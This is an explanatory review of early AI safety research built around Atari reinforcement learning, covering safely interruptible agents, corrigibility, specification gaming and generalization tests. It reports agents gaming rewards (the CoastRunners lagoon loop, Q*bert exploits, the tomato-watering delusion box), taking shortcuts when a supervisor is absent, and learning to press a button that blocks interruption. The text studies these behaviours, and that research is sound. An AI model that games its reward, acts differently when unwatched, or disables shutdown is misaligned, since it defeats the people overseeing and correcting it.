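Amodei and colleagues cite the *Nature* paper once, in an opening list of advances that also includes Go and self-driving cars. After that, they discuss Atari mainly as a test environment. They suggest giving an agent its reward only a few times, so that it has to learn from the score displayed on the screen. A harder version would let the agent alter the displayed score without changing the real one, creating a delusion box that researchers could build.

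"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) uses Atari as an example of an environment where mistakes do little harm. An agent exploring a game may lose points, but a robot helicopter can crash. DQN explores by pressing buttons at random, without trying to avoid danger. The paper warns that more purposeful exploration could be worse, and cites an extension of DQN as an example of such a method.

Amodei and colleagues complicate Russell's point about the missing robot arm by noting that it is possible in principle to run arbitrary code from within a Super Mario game. An agent that can only press a game's buttons might therefore be able to tamper with the software around it, though nobody had shown DQN doing this.

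"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" does not cite the Berkeley experiments with the PR2, although the robot's distance-based cost function was a good example of an imperfect goal. It does cite later work by Finn, Levine and Abbeel on learning a cost function from demonstrations, and it acknowledges discussions with Finn. It also gives the "trend towards end-to-end, fully autonomous systems" as a reason to look for general solutions instead of fixing each failure separately.

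### Interrupting an agent without teaching it to resist

The other prominent safety paper of June 2016, Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents*, came partly from DeepMind. They consider a robot that a person sometimes has to stop while it is still learning. If being stopped reduces its reward, the robot may learn to avoid the situations in which people stop it, or even to disable the stop button.

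In one example, a robot earns 0.6 for sorting a box inside a warehouse and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, someone has to shut the robot down and bring it in. The designers want the robot to prefer the outside job, but the shutdowns make that job look less rewarding than it is.

Whether the robot learns this unwanted lesson depends on the learning rule. Q-learning, the basis of DQN, computes its target from the best action available in the next state. *Sarsa*, a closely related method, uses the action that actually follows, $a'_{\text{taken}}$:

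$$r + \gamma\, Q(s',a'_{\text{taken}})$$

In a simplified version of the example, the robot either sorts one box or makes one trip outside. Going outside earns nothing in itself. Once there, carrying a box is worth 1 and being forced to stop is worth 0. The discount factor is 0.9.

| | Q-learning | Sarsa |
|---|---|---|
| Target for "go outside" if nobody intervenes | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Target if someone stops the robot | 0.9 | 0 |
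| Average, with half the trips stopped | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| Value of sorting a box inside | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Learned preference | Go outside | Stay inside |

Q-learning updates its value estimates using the best available action, even when the robot was forced to take a different one, so the interruption does not lower the value of going outside. Sarsa updates using the forced action, so the robot learns to stay inside. Orseau and Armstrong propose a variant, Safe Sarsa, that instead updates using an action drawn from the robot's own policy, as if nobody had intervened.

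#### What the proof assumes

The proof treats an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's policy, so that it is not part of the task:

$$\pi_{\text{interruptible}}(a\mid s)=\theta_t I(s)\,\pi_{\text{stop}}(a\mid s)+\bigl(1-\theta_t I(s)\bigr)\,\pi(a\mid s)$$

Here $\pi$ is the robot's own policy and $\pi_{\text{stop}}$ is the one imposed on it, such as standing still. $I(s)$ describes when an interruption should begin, and $\theta_t$ is the probability that it takes effect at time $t$.

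The probability that the robot obeys an interruption has to stay below 1 during learning, because a robot that people always stop in some situation never finds out what its own actions would achieve there. Orseau and Armstrong suggest, for example, $\theta_t = 1 - c/\log t$, where $c$ is at most 1. With $c = 1$, the robot would still ignore about 7% of interruptions after a million steps and 5% after a billion, which is a drawback in an emergency stop. A smaller $c$ reduces these figures but gives the robot fewer chances to learn from the situations in which people stop it.

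The proof for Q-learning also assumes that:

- there is a finite number of states, and the robot can always get from any one to any other;
- the robot tries every action in every state infinitely often, while its own random exploration fades away;
- the reward correctly describes the task.

The first assumption excludes irreversible accidents, which are one of the main reasons for wanting a stop button. The third excludes reward hacking. The guarantee also holds only in the limit, so the robot may still be biased after any finite amount of training.

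Orseau and Armstrong do not mention DQN, but their basic argument applies to it because DQN computes its targets in the same way as Q-learning. Their proof does not cover DQN, because it requires the Q-values to converge, and a neural network's may not. Learning about the best action while taking a different one protects Q-learning from interruption, but Tsitsiklis and Van Roy had identified it as one source of instability. Interruptions would also change which screens enter DQN's replay memory, and so which situations the network learns to judge well.

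"Safely Interruptible Agents" (2016) leaves open whether methods that adjust a policy directly can be made safe to interrupt, so it gives no guarantee for guided policy search, the method used on the PR2 robot.

Orseau and Armstrong also proved a weaker result for an ideal agent that no computer could run, in environments without randomness. They offered it as a counterexample to the claim that a superintelligent agent would resist being shut down. The agent acts as though nobody will ever interrupt it again, so it does not resist, and it also has no incentive to keep its stop button working.

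In its 2016 announcement *New paper safely interruptible agents*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) called the work a new approach to *corrigibility*, the study of agents that do not resist correction. Armstrong and MIRI researchers had already worked on corrigibility without using Atari or deep learning. Steve Omohundro had argued in 2007 that an agent pursuing almost any goal would have a reason to avoid being switched off.

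### The case against alarm

DQN could not play a second game without retraining, and it could do nothing outside the emulator. Some researchers thought that talk of superintelligence was far ahead of what such systems could do. Amodei and colleagues cite Ernest Davis and Neil Lawrence, who had both responded to Bostrom's book, for the objection that discussions of extreme scenarios can become needlessly speculative and imprecise.

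In 2009, a panel of the main American AI society, chaired by Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman, had already reported "overall skepticism" about an *intelligence explosion*, in which machines rapidly improve themselves. The panel still recommended research on how to prevent unexpected behaviour, and both chairs later signed the open letter.

Russell and colleagues replied that the chance of human-level AI need only be large enough to matter, just as people insure their homes against unlikely fires. They also pointed out that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" less than a day before Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction. The insurance argument is a good reason to do some research, but it does not settle how much or what kind. The Rutherford story shows only that eminent sceptics are sometimes wrong.

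Amodei and colleagues gave a stronger reply because they conceded part of the objection, agreeing that extreme scenarios were unnecessary and that in simple systems these problems might not occur or might be easy to correct. They argued that the failures would become more common and more harmful as agents grew more capable and worked with less supervision. Researchers could test this claim, unlike an argument about a distant superintelligence.

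### Which way the influence ran

Researchers had described the central ideas before any deep network played Atari: agents that seize their own reward, robots that satisfy a badly written goal, and machines that avoid being switched off. The mathematics of safe interruptibility is based on tabular Q-learning, which is much older than DQN. These arguments would have been much the same if DeepMind had never published its Atari results.

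The results had more effect on the timing of safety research. Amodei and colleagues argue for studying accidents now because RL is progressing and agents are becoming more complex. They suggest that reward hacking had received little attention because earlier agents were too simple to do it dangerously. DQN was a prominent part of that progress, but so were Go programs and self-driving cars, and the sources do not show how much DQN contributed on its own. The safety papers contain even less evidence of influence from the Berkeley robot.

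Safety theory also had some influence on DeepMind, the laboratory that built DQN. Orseau was at a French research institute when he wrote about the delusion box in 2011, and by January 2015 he was at Google DeepMind. DeepMind's success with Atari probably made it easier to hire researchers like him, though that is an inference from the dates.

The clearest practical contribution was a set of ready-made test environments. In 2017, Christiano, Amodei, Legg and others trained Atari agents on human judgements instead of the game score, an approach close to what *Concrete Problems* had proposed. Atari was less suitable for studying other problems because the score served as both the reward and the measure of success, so an agent that exploited a flaw in a game would appear to play well.

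The DeepMind paper *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic, Orseau, Legg and colleagues, 2017) introduced small artificial worlds to test for reward gaming, unsafe interruption and other problems. In each world, the agent receives a reward, and a separate *performance function* that it never sees measures whether it did what the designers wanted.

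## 2013–2018: agents that raise the score without doing the task

Atari researchers had already seen agents earn excellent scores by doing things nobody wanted, which is the problem the gridworlds' hidden performance function addresses. Some of the earliest Atari cases came from a method that used neither Q-learning nor discounting.

### Endless scoring loops

Hausknecht, Lehman and colleagues (2014), in *A Neuroevolution Approach to General Atari Game Playing*, used a process modelled on natural selection to search for good networks. For each of 61 games, their program had 100 networks play once each, bred the next generation mainly from the high scorers, and repeated this for 150 generations. A network's weights stayed fixed while it played, and only its final score counted.

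On three games, the program found networks that could have gone on scoring for ever. Only a limit of 50,000 frames, just under 14 minutes of play, kept their scores finite. The project's video page, the University of Texas at Austin's *A Neuroevolution Approach to General Atari Game Playing*, shows what they did:

- **Krull:** the player earns an extra life by surviving a stage called the Widow of the Web, loses it while crossing a desert, and ends up back at the web.
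- **Elevator Action:** the player repeats a series of timed jumps and ducks, dodging bullets and defeating enemies. Bullets sometimes touch the player and even start the death animation without killing it, which may be a bug in the game.
- **Gopher:** the player defends its last carrot from the gopher with very fast blows of a shovel.

The loop in Krull is a better example of an exploit than the one in Gopher. Hausknecht and colleagues thought the Krull loop was probably a design flaw, because most Atari games make each extra life harder to earn by awarding it at ever higher scores. In Gopher, the player is supposed to defend the carrots, and the network just does this too well for the game to end.

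Other networks learned odd strategies that did not loop. In Kung Fu Master, one stood still and hit whatever came near instead of exploring the map. It scored 99,800 points, while the best reported human score was 65,130. In Beam Rider, another hovered between two lanes, where it was invulnerable, though it had to leave this position to shoot. The group called such policies "in some sense an expected result" of optimising only the final score.

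### Would random moves prevent this?

Mnih and colleagues cited a 2013 version of this work in their first DQN paper and argued that their test was harder to exploit. The games had no randomness and the emulator could restart them from exactly the same state, so a network could succeed by finding one sequence of moves that happened to work, even if any small disturbance would probably ruin it. DQN was tested with some random moves, so it had to handle many different situations.

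An experiment by Hausknecht and colleagues supports the first part of this argument. They replaced the game screen with random specks that appeared in the same order every time. The evolved networks could see nothing useful about the game, yet they scored about as well as earlier RL agents with hand-designed features, and far better than random play. They must have memorized sequences of moves. Networks that received the positions of objects scored even higher, so they were not relying on memory alone.

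At 15 decisions a second, one random move in 20 comes to 45 a minute, enough to disrupt most memorised sequences. But an agent that reacts to the screen can recover from a wrong move. The Gopher player depended on quick reactions, so its loop might well have survived the random moves. Random moves test whether a strategy is robust, but a robust strategy may still not be the one the designers intended.

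### The boat that never finished

The best-known case comes from the racing game CoastRunners. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei describe training an RL agent on the game using Universe, OpenAI's software for training and testing agents.

Most people who play CoastRunners try to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress through the course. OpenAI assumed that a high score would go with finishing the race, and included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

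The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to arrive just as they reappeared. It never finished the race, and the boat repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored on average 20% more than human players. OpenAI did not say which RL algorithm it used.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why circling can pay. Suppose the boat collects 3 points every 60 steps, starting now, and the discount factor is 0.99. If it circles for ever, its return is

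$$3 + 3\times 0.99^{60} + 3\times 0.99^{120} + \dots = \frac{3}{1-0.99^{60}} \approx 6.6$$

Now suppose that finishing the race is worth 10 points and takes 400 steps. Leaving aside any targets on the way, that return is

$$10 \times 0.99^{400} \approx 0.18$$

The finish would have to be worth about 370 points to match the lagoon. Discounting widens this gap, but even without it the boat would collect 21 points in the lagoon during those 400 steps, compared with 10 for finishing.

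The result also depended on the track. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of such cases, argue that the agent would probably not have learned to circle if the targets had been elsewhere or the course had had no lagoon. They did not test this, but the calculation points the same way. If the targets did not reappear, the lagoon would pay 3 points once, and the boat would have to move on to score again. (They also call CoastRunners an Atari game, which it is not.)

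Clark and Amodei suggested letting the agent learn from human players or from feedback on its behaviour. They also suggested training it on many similar games, from which it might infer that the goal of a race is to finish. They warned that this training could also transfer mistakes. An agent that had learned from games with only a small penalty for driving off the road might treat it as a minor error in a setting where it is serious.

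### Dying for points

In Road Runner, a bird flees from a coyote and earns points for eating birdseed and knocking the coyote out. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes an exploit in which the agent gets itself killed at a precise moment. The game then makes the agent repeat part of Level 1, where it earns more than it would on Level 2, which takes a long time to master. The paper credits the discovery to Bellemare and others (2016).

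Their own agent also found a version of this exploit. It used A3C, an RL method that adjusts a policy directly. Its network output a probability for each action, and the agent drew its next move at random from those probabilities, but this randomness did not prevent the exploit.

Unlike the lagoon exploit, the Road Runner exploit is probably not the best way to score. Saunders and colleagues call it a *local optimum*: small changes in behaviour lower the score, but a very different way of playing would raise it. A player gains by dying only while it is still bad at Level 2, since a strong player scores more by moving on to that level.

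In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) found two exploits in Q\*bert, a game in which the player hops between platforms and avoids enemies. They used nearly the same network as the 2015 DQN but trained it with an *evolution strategy*, a simple method from the 1970s. In each round, the program made 798 randomly altered copies of the network, let each play one game, and moved the weights towards those of the 50 best.

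The researchers found both exploits by watching the trained networks play. In one, the agent collected some points and then stopped trying to complete the level. It waited until an enemy was right next to it and jumped off the platform. The enemy followed and died as well, which earned the agent enough points for a new life, and the agent repeated the move.

In the other, the agent completed the first level and then jumped around, seemingly at random. For reasons the researchers could not explain, the game did not move on to the second level. The platforms started to blink, and the score climbed to nearly a million.

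This network averaged 263,242 points over 30 test games, about 14 times the human score in the 2013 DQN paper. But 22 of the 30 games ended with a low score, and the games differed only in how long the agent waited at the start. Random moves during testing would probably have broken this exploit, which is the fragile kind that Mnih and colleagues had in mind.

How researchers handle lost lives also affects what an agent learns. Chrabaszcz and colleagues let training games continue after a death so that the network could learn strategies spanning several lives. DQN's 2015 training treated each lost life as the end of the game, so DQN would probably have assigned little value to dying in Road Runner or Q\*bert, where the benefits come mostly afterwards.

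### Tests with a hidden measure of success

Nobody could tell from the scores in these games that anything was wrong. Leike and colleagues designed their gridworlds to measure the difference between an agent's score and how well it did the intended task.

One of them is a simplified CoastRunners. The boat moves around a ring of eight tiles, four of which carry arrows pointing clockwise. It earns 3 points each time it enters an arrow tile in the direction of the arrow, and every step costs 1 point. The hidden performance function measures net clockwise movement. The boat can also step on and off a single arrow tile, earning 3 points every second step without getting anywhere. Over an episode of 100 steps, the totals are:

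| Behaviour | Visible reward | Laps completed |
|---|---|---|
| Sails round without a mistake | 50 | 12.5 |
| Steps on and off one arrow tile | 50 | 0 |
| Sails round but wastes four steps | 44 | 12 |

In CoastRunners, circling earned a higher reward than racing, whereas here a perfect race and a two-step movement that goes nowhere earn the same. But the two-step movement is presumably easier to learn than a full lap, and a boat that races imperfectly earns less.

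Leike and colleagues trained Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, and A2C, a close relative of A3C, for a million steps. Both learned to go back and forth instead of racing. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) reports the same behaviour in agents trained with PPO, another common RL method. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) gave the test to language models without explaining the goal or the reward. GPT-5-Mini exploited the arrow tile, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed a lap.

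Both of the 2017 agents also failed these tests:

- **Tomato watering:** the agent earns reward for every tomato plant that looks watered. Standing in a certain square puts a bucket over its head, and every plant then looks watered. This is a small working version of Ring and Orseau's delusion box, and both agents used it.
- **Absent supervisor:** a shortcut costs 30 points, but only when a supervisor is present. Both agents took the shortcut when the supervisor was away.
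- **Side effects:** a box stands in the way of the goal. Both agents pushed it into a position from which they could not move it back, because the route that avoided this was longer.

In a fourth test, the agent could press a button that stopped people from interrupting it. A2C learned to press it, but Rainbow, a form of Q-learning, did not, as Orseau and Armstrong's theory predicts.

Leike and colleagues acknowledge that it may seem unfair to judge an agent by a measure it never sees. They say they expected the failures because neither algorithm has any way of dealing with a wrong reward, so their results demonstrate the problem clearly but should not surprise anyone. Their better argument is that an agent has no incentive to correct a faulty reward, whereas it does have an incentive to learn to avoid lava, because it loses reward when it falls in.

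### Collecting the cases

By 2018 many such stories were circulating, and it was often hard to know which were true. Victoria Krakovna, one of the gridworlds' designers, published a list of 30 of them in *Specification gaming examples in AI* (2018). "Specification gaming" is another name for reward hacking. By 2020 the list had grown to about 60, according to *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020).

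In one example, a robot arm had to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so the arm turned the block upside down instead of lifting it. Like the PR2's cost function, this reward measured positions rather than whether the task was completed.

The list shows that reward hacking happens with many methods and tasks, but not how often. People contribute striking cases and leave out the many runs in which an agent did the task as intended.

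### A formal definition

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare two reward functions: a *proxy*, which the agent receives, and the *true* reward, which describes what people want. Let $J(\pi)$ be the return that policy $\pi$ can expect. The two reward functions are *hackable* if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

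In other words, switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ looks like an improvement but makes things worse. The gridworld boat race meets this definition, because stepping on and off one tile earns more reward than racing imperfectly but completes no laps.

Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each with a true value of 1. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. Adding the bedroom makes the proxy unhackable, as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. The proxy still omits the kitchen, but it never ranks a worse choice above a better one.

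That changes once the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans the attic half the time and otherwise cleans nothing has an expected reward of 0.5 under both the proxy and the true reward. One that always cleans only the kitchen gets 0 from the proxy and 1 from the true reward, so it ranks lower by the proxy even though it is the better robot.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, under very general conditions, raising the return on a proxy reward can lower the return on the true one. A pair of reward functions is unhackable if no change of policy raises one return and lowers the other. If all policies are allowed, including those that choose actions at random, a pair is unhackable only if both functions rank all policies identically or one of them values all policies equally. Unless one of these conditions holds, some small change in behaviour raises one return and lowers the other, because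 a policy's return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. Considering only policies that score well on the proxy, or that are nearly free of randomness, does not avoid the problem. With a finite set of policies, however, useful unhackable proxies always exist.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls this definition canonical but particularly strict. Skalse and colleagues also think it may be too strict, because it counts harmless cases. A dishwashing robot could in theory earn a low proxy reward by solving climate change, but it is very unlikely to do so while learning to wash dishes. The theorem shows that almost any imperfect reward can be hacked, but it doesn't show that a particular agent will hack it.

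The definition also requires someone to write down the true reward. Nobody has done that for Kung Fu Master, so the definition doesn't determine whether standing still and hitting everything is a hack or a legitimate but dull way to play.

### Are these only badly written rewards?

Krakovna and colleagues attribute such behaviour to a misspecified task, not to a flaw in the RL algorithm, which did its job but was given the wrong reward. They add that loopholes do not matter to a researcher who only wants to compare algorithms on Atari.

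The boat race supports the objection, because a small change repairs it. Suppose the boat loses 3 points whenever it leaves an arrow tile backwards. Stepping on and off now gains nothing and still costs 1 point per step, while racing earns as much as before. This follows the idea behind *potential-based shaping*, a standard way of adding rewards for progress without changing which policy is best. The extra reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ is

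$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\Phi$ measures how far the agent has got. Whatever it gains by moving forward, it loses by moving back.

Other cases are harder to repair. The blinking platforms in Q\*bert came from a bug in the game, not from a bad scoring rule, and the researchers learned of the bug only because a network found it. Dharna and colleagues distinguish flawed rewards from environments that allow behavior nobody intended, though they admit the boundary is fuzzy.

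Sometimes the right reward is easy to write down but useless for training. NetHack is a dungeon game that the player wins by fetching an amulet from the bottom and returning to the surface. A program can easily detect a win, but wins are so rare that an agent rewarded only for winning would learn nothing, so researchers commonly train on the game score. Dharna and colleagues report that many high-scoring agents in a 2021 competition stayed on the early levels and killed monsters over and over.

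Exploits and clever strategies come from the same search. The evolution strategy that found the Q\*bert exploits also learned, with the same settings, to dig a tunnel in Breakout like DQN's. People admire the tunnel because breaking bricks is the point of the game, but the training process doesn't include that information.

Krakovna and colleagues also compare the upturned Lego block with Move 37, a move by DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo that astonished experts and helped it win. They place the two on a spectrum and write that "we don't have an objective way to distinguish between them". That claim is too strong for the Lego block, since anyone can see that the red block is not on top of the blue one, but it is true of the optimiser, which uses only the reward.

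The rewards may still have been badly written, but blaming them offers little comfort. A less inventive search would miss the tunnels in Breakout as well as the exploits, so the agent needs better information about what people want. Researchers soon tried to supply this information through human judgements, but agents learned to exploit those too.

Krakovna and colleagues expect the problem to grow as algorithms improve, because a strong algorithm can find an intricate loophole that a weak one would miss. That is likely in games where the exploit is the best way to score, as in the lagoon. But in Road Runner, a better agent would probably play Level 2 instead of dying on purpose.

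## 2015–2018: tests of what the Atari agents had learned

An agent can also earn a high score with a skill that works only under the exact conditions it was trained in. DeepMind's tests on unmodified games could not show how narrow its agents' skills were. Between 2015 and 2018, several groups tested this by changing the starting position, the timing of the moves, the layout of the screen, the rules or individual pixels.

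### The Brute

The Atari 2600 had no source of random numbers, and the original ALE did not add one. An agent can therefore do well by repeating a memorised sequence of moves, as the evolved networks had shown.

Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, describe a program called the Brute, which records every sequence of moves it has tried as a branching tree. Since nothing in the game is random, it needs to try a move only once to learn what follows from it. The program works back from the ends of the branches to find the best path so far, repeats that path in the next game, and occasionally makes a random move in search of a better one. It treats every history as a separate case, so it can't apply what it learns in one position to another that looks almost the same.

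In a 2015 comparison, the Brute outscored the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games. DQN's own tests had included some random moves, but a high Atari score did not generally prove that an agent could react to events. Outside an emulator, repeating the same moves rarely leads to exactly the same result, so an agent like the Brute would be of little use.

### Starting from a person's game

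The random wait at the start of DeepMind's test games did little to vary some of them. According to Machado and colleagues, it has no effect in Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road.

Nair, Srinivasan and colleagues (2015), in *Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a harder test called *human starts*. They recorded a professional player on each of the 49 games and picked 100 random moments from the recordings. The agent took over from each moment and played until the game ended or 30 minutes had passed, including the time the person had already played. Only the points the agent won counted.

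These are some of DQN's scores on the two tests, on the scale where 0% is random play and 100% is the professional:

| Game | After a random wait | From human starts |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1,327% | 1,149% |
| Kangaroo | 224% | 98% |
| Pong | 132% | 102% |
| Tutankham | 112% | 16% |
| Up 'n Down | 93% | 28% |
| Asterix | 70% | −0.5% |
| Wizard of Wor | 67% | −15% |

DQN reached 75% of the human level on 29 games in the original test, but on only 19 from human starts. Other differences between the tests may explain part of this drop. The original games lasted at most five minutes, and the professional's scores also changed between the tests, doubling in Seaquest, for example.

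That cannot explain the worst results, however. DQN scored lower on seven games than an agent that started from the same positions and pressed buttons at random. In Wizard of Wor, random play averaged 804 points and DQN averaged 246. The starting positions were ordinary ones that a good player had reached, but DQN would seldom have reached them through its own play. An agent that takes over a task from a person halfway through could face the same problem.

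The human-start test appeared in a paper mainly about Gorila, a version of DQN in which 100 copies of the agent play at once and pool what they learn. Gorila beat ordinary DQN on 31 of the 49 games after a random wait, and on 41 from human starts. In Wizard of Wor, it scored 10,431 from human starts. Nair and colleagues suggested that the 100 copies, each playing slightly differently, saw many more situations. They did not separate the effect of this variety from the effect of the extra computing power.

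### Sticky actions

Human starts change only the first position. After that the game is as predictable as before, so a program could still memorise a sequence of actions for each start. Fair starting points are also hard to pick, because an agent that takes over late in a game of Pong cannot score 21.

Machado and colleagues therefore added randomness that lasts for the whole game. With *sticky actions*, the emulator sometimes ignores the agent's latest choice and repeats the previous action:

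$$A_t=\begin{cases}a_t & \text{with probability } 0.75\\ A_{t-1} & \text{with probability } 0.25\end{cases}$$

Here $a_t$ is the action the agent chooses and $A_t$ is the one the emulator carries out. The rule applies to every frame, and agents usually hold each action for four frames. A new action therefore takes effect on the first frame 75% of the time, by the second 94%, and by the fourth more than 99%. An agent that watches the screen can easily adjust to these delays. A memorised sequence soon goes wrong, because the chance that 20 changes of action all take effect on time is $0.75^{20}$, or about 0.3%.

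Replacing some moves with random ones would also disrupt memorisation, but it can lower the score of an agent that plays well. In Q\*bert, one wrong hop sends the player off the pyramid. Sticky actions, by contrast, only repeat a move the agent has just chosen.

The group trained the Brute and DQN for 50 million frames on five games, with and without sticky actions:

| Game | Brute, predictable game | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, predictable game | DQN, sticky actions |
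|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

The Brute beat DQN on Asterix and Space Invaders when the games were predictable, but lost most of its score on every game when they were unpredictable. DQN's scores hardly changed, which is good evidence that it responds to the screen.

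But each agent in the table trained and played under the same conditions. The results show that DQN can learn to play well despite small random delays, but they don't show that an agent trained without delays could withstand them. An earlier experiment by Hausknecht and Stone, using networks produced by simulated evolution, suggests that this difference matters. Networks that relied on memorisation and had evolved without randomness did much worse under even mild disturbances. Networks evolved with some randomness scored lower in the predictable games but held up better in the disturbed ones.

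A new version of the ALE included sticky actions. They make it harder to pass a test by memorising moves, but the agent still meets the same maze, enemies and colours as in training.

### Breakout with a raised paddle

In *Schema Networks*, Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017) changed the layout of the game instead. They worked at Vicarious, an AI company, and wanted to show the advantages of a method that learns how a game works rather than which move to make.

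Unlike DQN, the Schema Network learns small rules of cause and effect, such as what happens to the ball when it meets the paddle. To choose a move, it starts from a future reward and works back through the rules to find actions that would lead to it. If someone moves the bricks, the rules still hold and the program can make a new plan.

The group trained both the Schema Network and A3C, the method from the Road Runner experiment, on ordinary versions of Breakout. They then tested them on altered versions without further training:

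| Version of Breakout | A3C, picture only | A3C, with objects labelled | Schema Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | not reported | not reported | 36.3 |
| Paddle a few pixels higher | 0.6 | 11.1 | 41.4 |
| Wall in the middle of the screen | 9.6 | 8.0 | 35.2 |
| One group of bricks that reappears elsewhere when hit | 6.8 | 6.9 | 21.4 |
| Three balls to keep in play, no bricks | −39.4 | −17.5 | −0.1 |

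In another test, six colours of brick earned a point and two took a point away. The colours were mixed during training, but in the test all the bricks that earned points were on one side. A player who knows what each colour does should aim for that side. The Schema Network averaged 5.8 points, while A3C averaged −3.8 from the picture alone and 1.6 with labels.

The table is weaker evidence against deep RL than it looks. Without A3C's score on the standard game, we can't tell how much worse the changes made it play. A3C trained for only 200,000 frames, compared with 200 million for DQN. Its results also varied enormously, with a standard deviation of 20 around an average of 0.6 when the paddle was raised. A vision system gave the Schema Network a list of objects and their positions, so it did not have to learn to identify them from pixels. For this reason, the group gave one version of A3C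 similar labels.

Raising the paddle in the Breakout experiment slightly changed the movements the game required, but not the knowledge. An agent that has learned only the movements may have to start again after such a change. A small shift in the position of a robot's tools could cause the same difficulty.

### One filled line in Amidar

In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) ran a more careful test on Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man. The player avoids five enemies while moving along a grid of lines, and earns points the first time it covers each segment. In the original game, the player and the enemies always start in the same places, and the enemies follow a fixed timetable.

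The group wrote a copy of Amidar in which they could change one thing at a time. They trained an improved version of DQN on the normal game until its score levelled off, after about 50 million actions, and then tried five kinds of change:

- filling in between one and four of the line segments before the game starts;
- starting the player in a random place, away from the enemies;
- moving one enemy up to 20 steps along its path;
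- removing between one and four enemies;
- adding one line segment to the grid.

In one example, they filled in a single segment, which left the player slightly less to do, yet the agent's reward fell to about a tenth of its usual level. Filled segments and random starting positions caused the worst failures. The agent often stood still until an enemy caught it, sometimes without covering a single segment.

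To check that they had not just made the game harder, Witty and colleagues trained new agents on each altered version. On four of the five versions, these agents reached 74% to 94% of the original agent's score on the normal game. On the fifth, which had fewer enemies, the new agent reached only 14%, so a low score on that version is weak evidence about the original agent's ability to adapt.

The group also compared the network's value estimates with the rewards the agent later collected. The errors were small and went in both directions in the normal game, but in the altered games the network always overestimated, and the errors were largest where the agent played worst. The estimates would therefore have misled anyone who relied on them to decide whether to trust the agent.

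Activity in the network's last layer was a better warning sign. It differed between the altered games and training, most of all for the changes that did the most damage. A monitor that detected unfamiliar activity might therefore have caught some of these failures, although the group did not build one.

These results come from one game with a fixed timetable, which rewards an agent for settling into a routine. They would probably be less dramatic in a game that already varies a great deal. Someone testing an agent for use in the world could easily leave out a change like a partly finished board, because a person would not think of it as a new situation.

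### Game modes made for people

Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018), in *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, tested agents using the alternative modes and difficulty settings that Atari's designers had put into the games to entertain people. This avoided a problem with researchers inventing their own changes, which is that they can choose ones that suit their argument.

They trained DQN on the default settings of four games for 50 million frames, then tested it on nine other settings. For comparison, they trained new networks from scratch on each of the nine for just as long:

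| Game and setting | Trained on default settings | Trained on this setting |
|---|---|---|
| Freeway: more and faster vehicles | 0.2 | 4.8 |
| Freeway: the same, with a harsher penalty for collisions | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Freeway: some vehicles change speed | 15.8 | 29.9 |
| Hero: starts at level 5 | 82 | 1,425 |
| Hero: starts at a later level still | 34 | 326 |
| Breakout: bricks invisible until hit | 43 | 68 |
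| Space Invaders: shields move | 259 | 754 |
| Space Invaders: shields move, wider ship | 140 | 699 |
| Space Invaders: aliens invisible until hit | 179 | 518 |

The most informative result is in the third row, where the vehicles look the same as in the default game and only their speed varies. An agent that had been close to perfect still lost half its score. A policy of going up and avoiding the cars would have worked in every version of Freeway, so DQN had evidently learned something more specific. The results for Hero are harder to interpret because its later levels are more difficult and the agent normally got no further than level 3 or 4.

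Farebrother and colleagues also tested the Freeway agent every 500,000 frames during training. In the modes with more vehicles, its score first rose along with its score on the default game, then fell as it trained further on the default game. This is the usual sign of *overfitting*, in which a network adapts to details of its training data that do not hold elsewhere.

#### What regularisation repaired

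*Regularisation* is a family of methods for reducing overfitting. The group combined two of them. *Dropout* switches off a random selection of the network's units at each training step, so that the network cannot depend on any small group of them. *L2 regularisation* adds a penalty for large weights to the loss:

$$L_{\text{total}}(\theta)=L_{\text{DQN}}(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

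Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, and $\lambda$, set to 0.0001, controls the strength of the penalty.

Regularisation alone did not produce agents that could switch to a new setting. It helped in all three Freeway modes, raising the score from 15.8 to 20.6 when vehicles changed speed and from 0.2 to 5.8 when there were more of them. But an agent that repeated the best single action scored 5.0 in the mode with more vehicles, so 5.8 is a weak result. The group had also chosen the strength of the regularisation by experimenting on Freeway. In the other games the effects were mixed, and in Breakout the score fell from 43 to 31.

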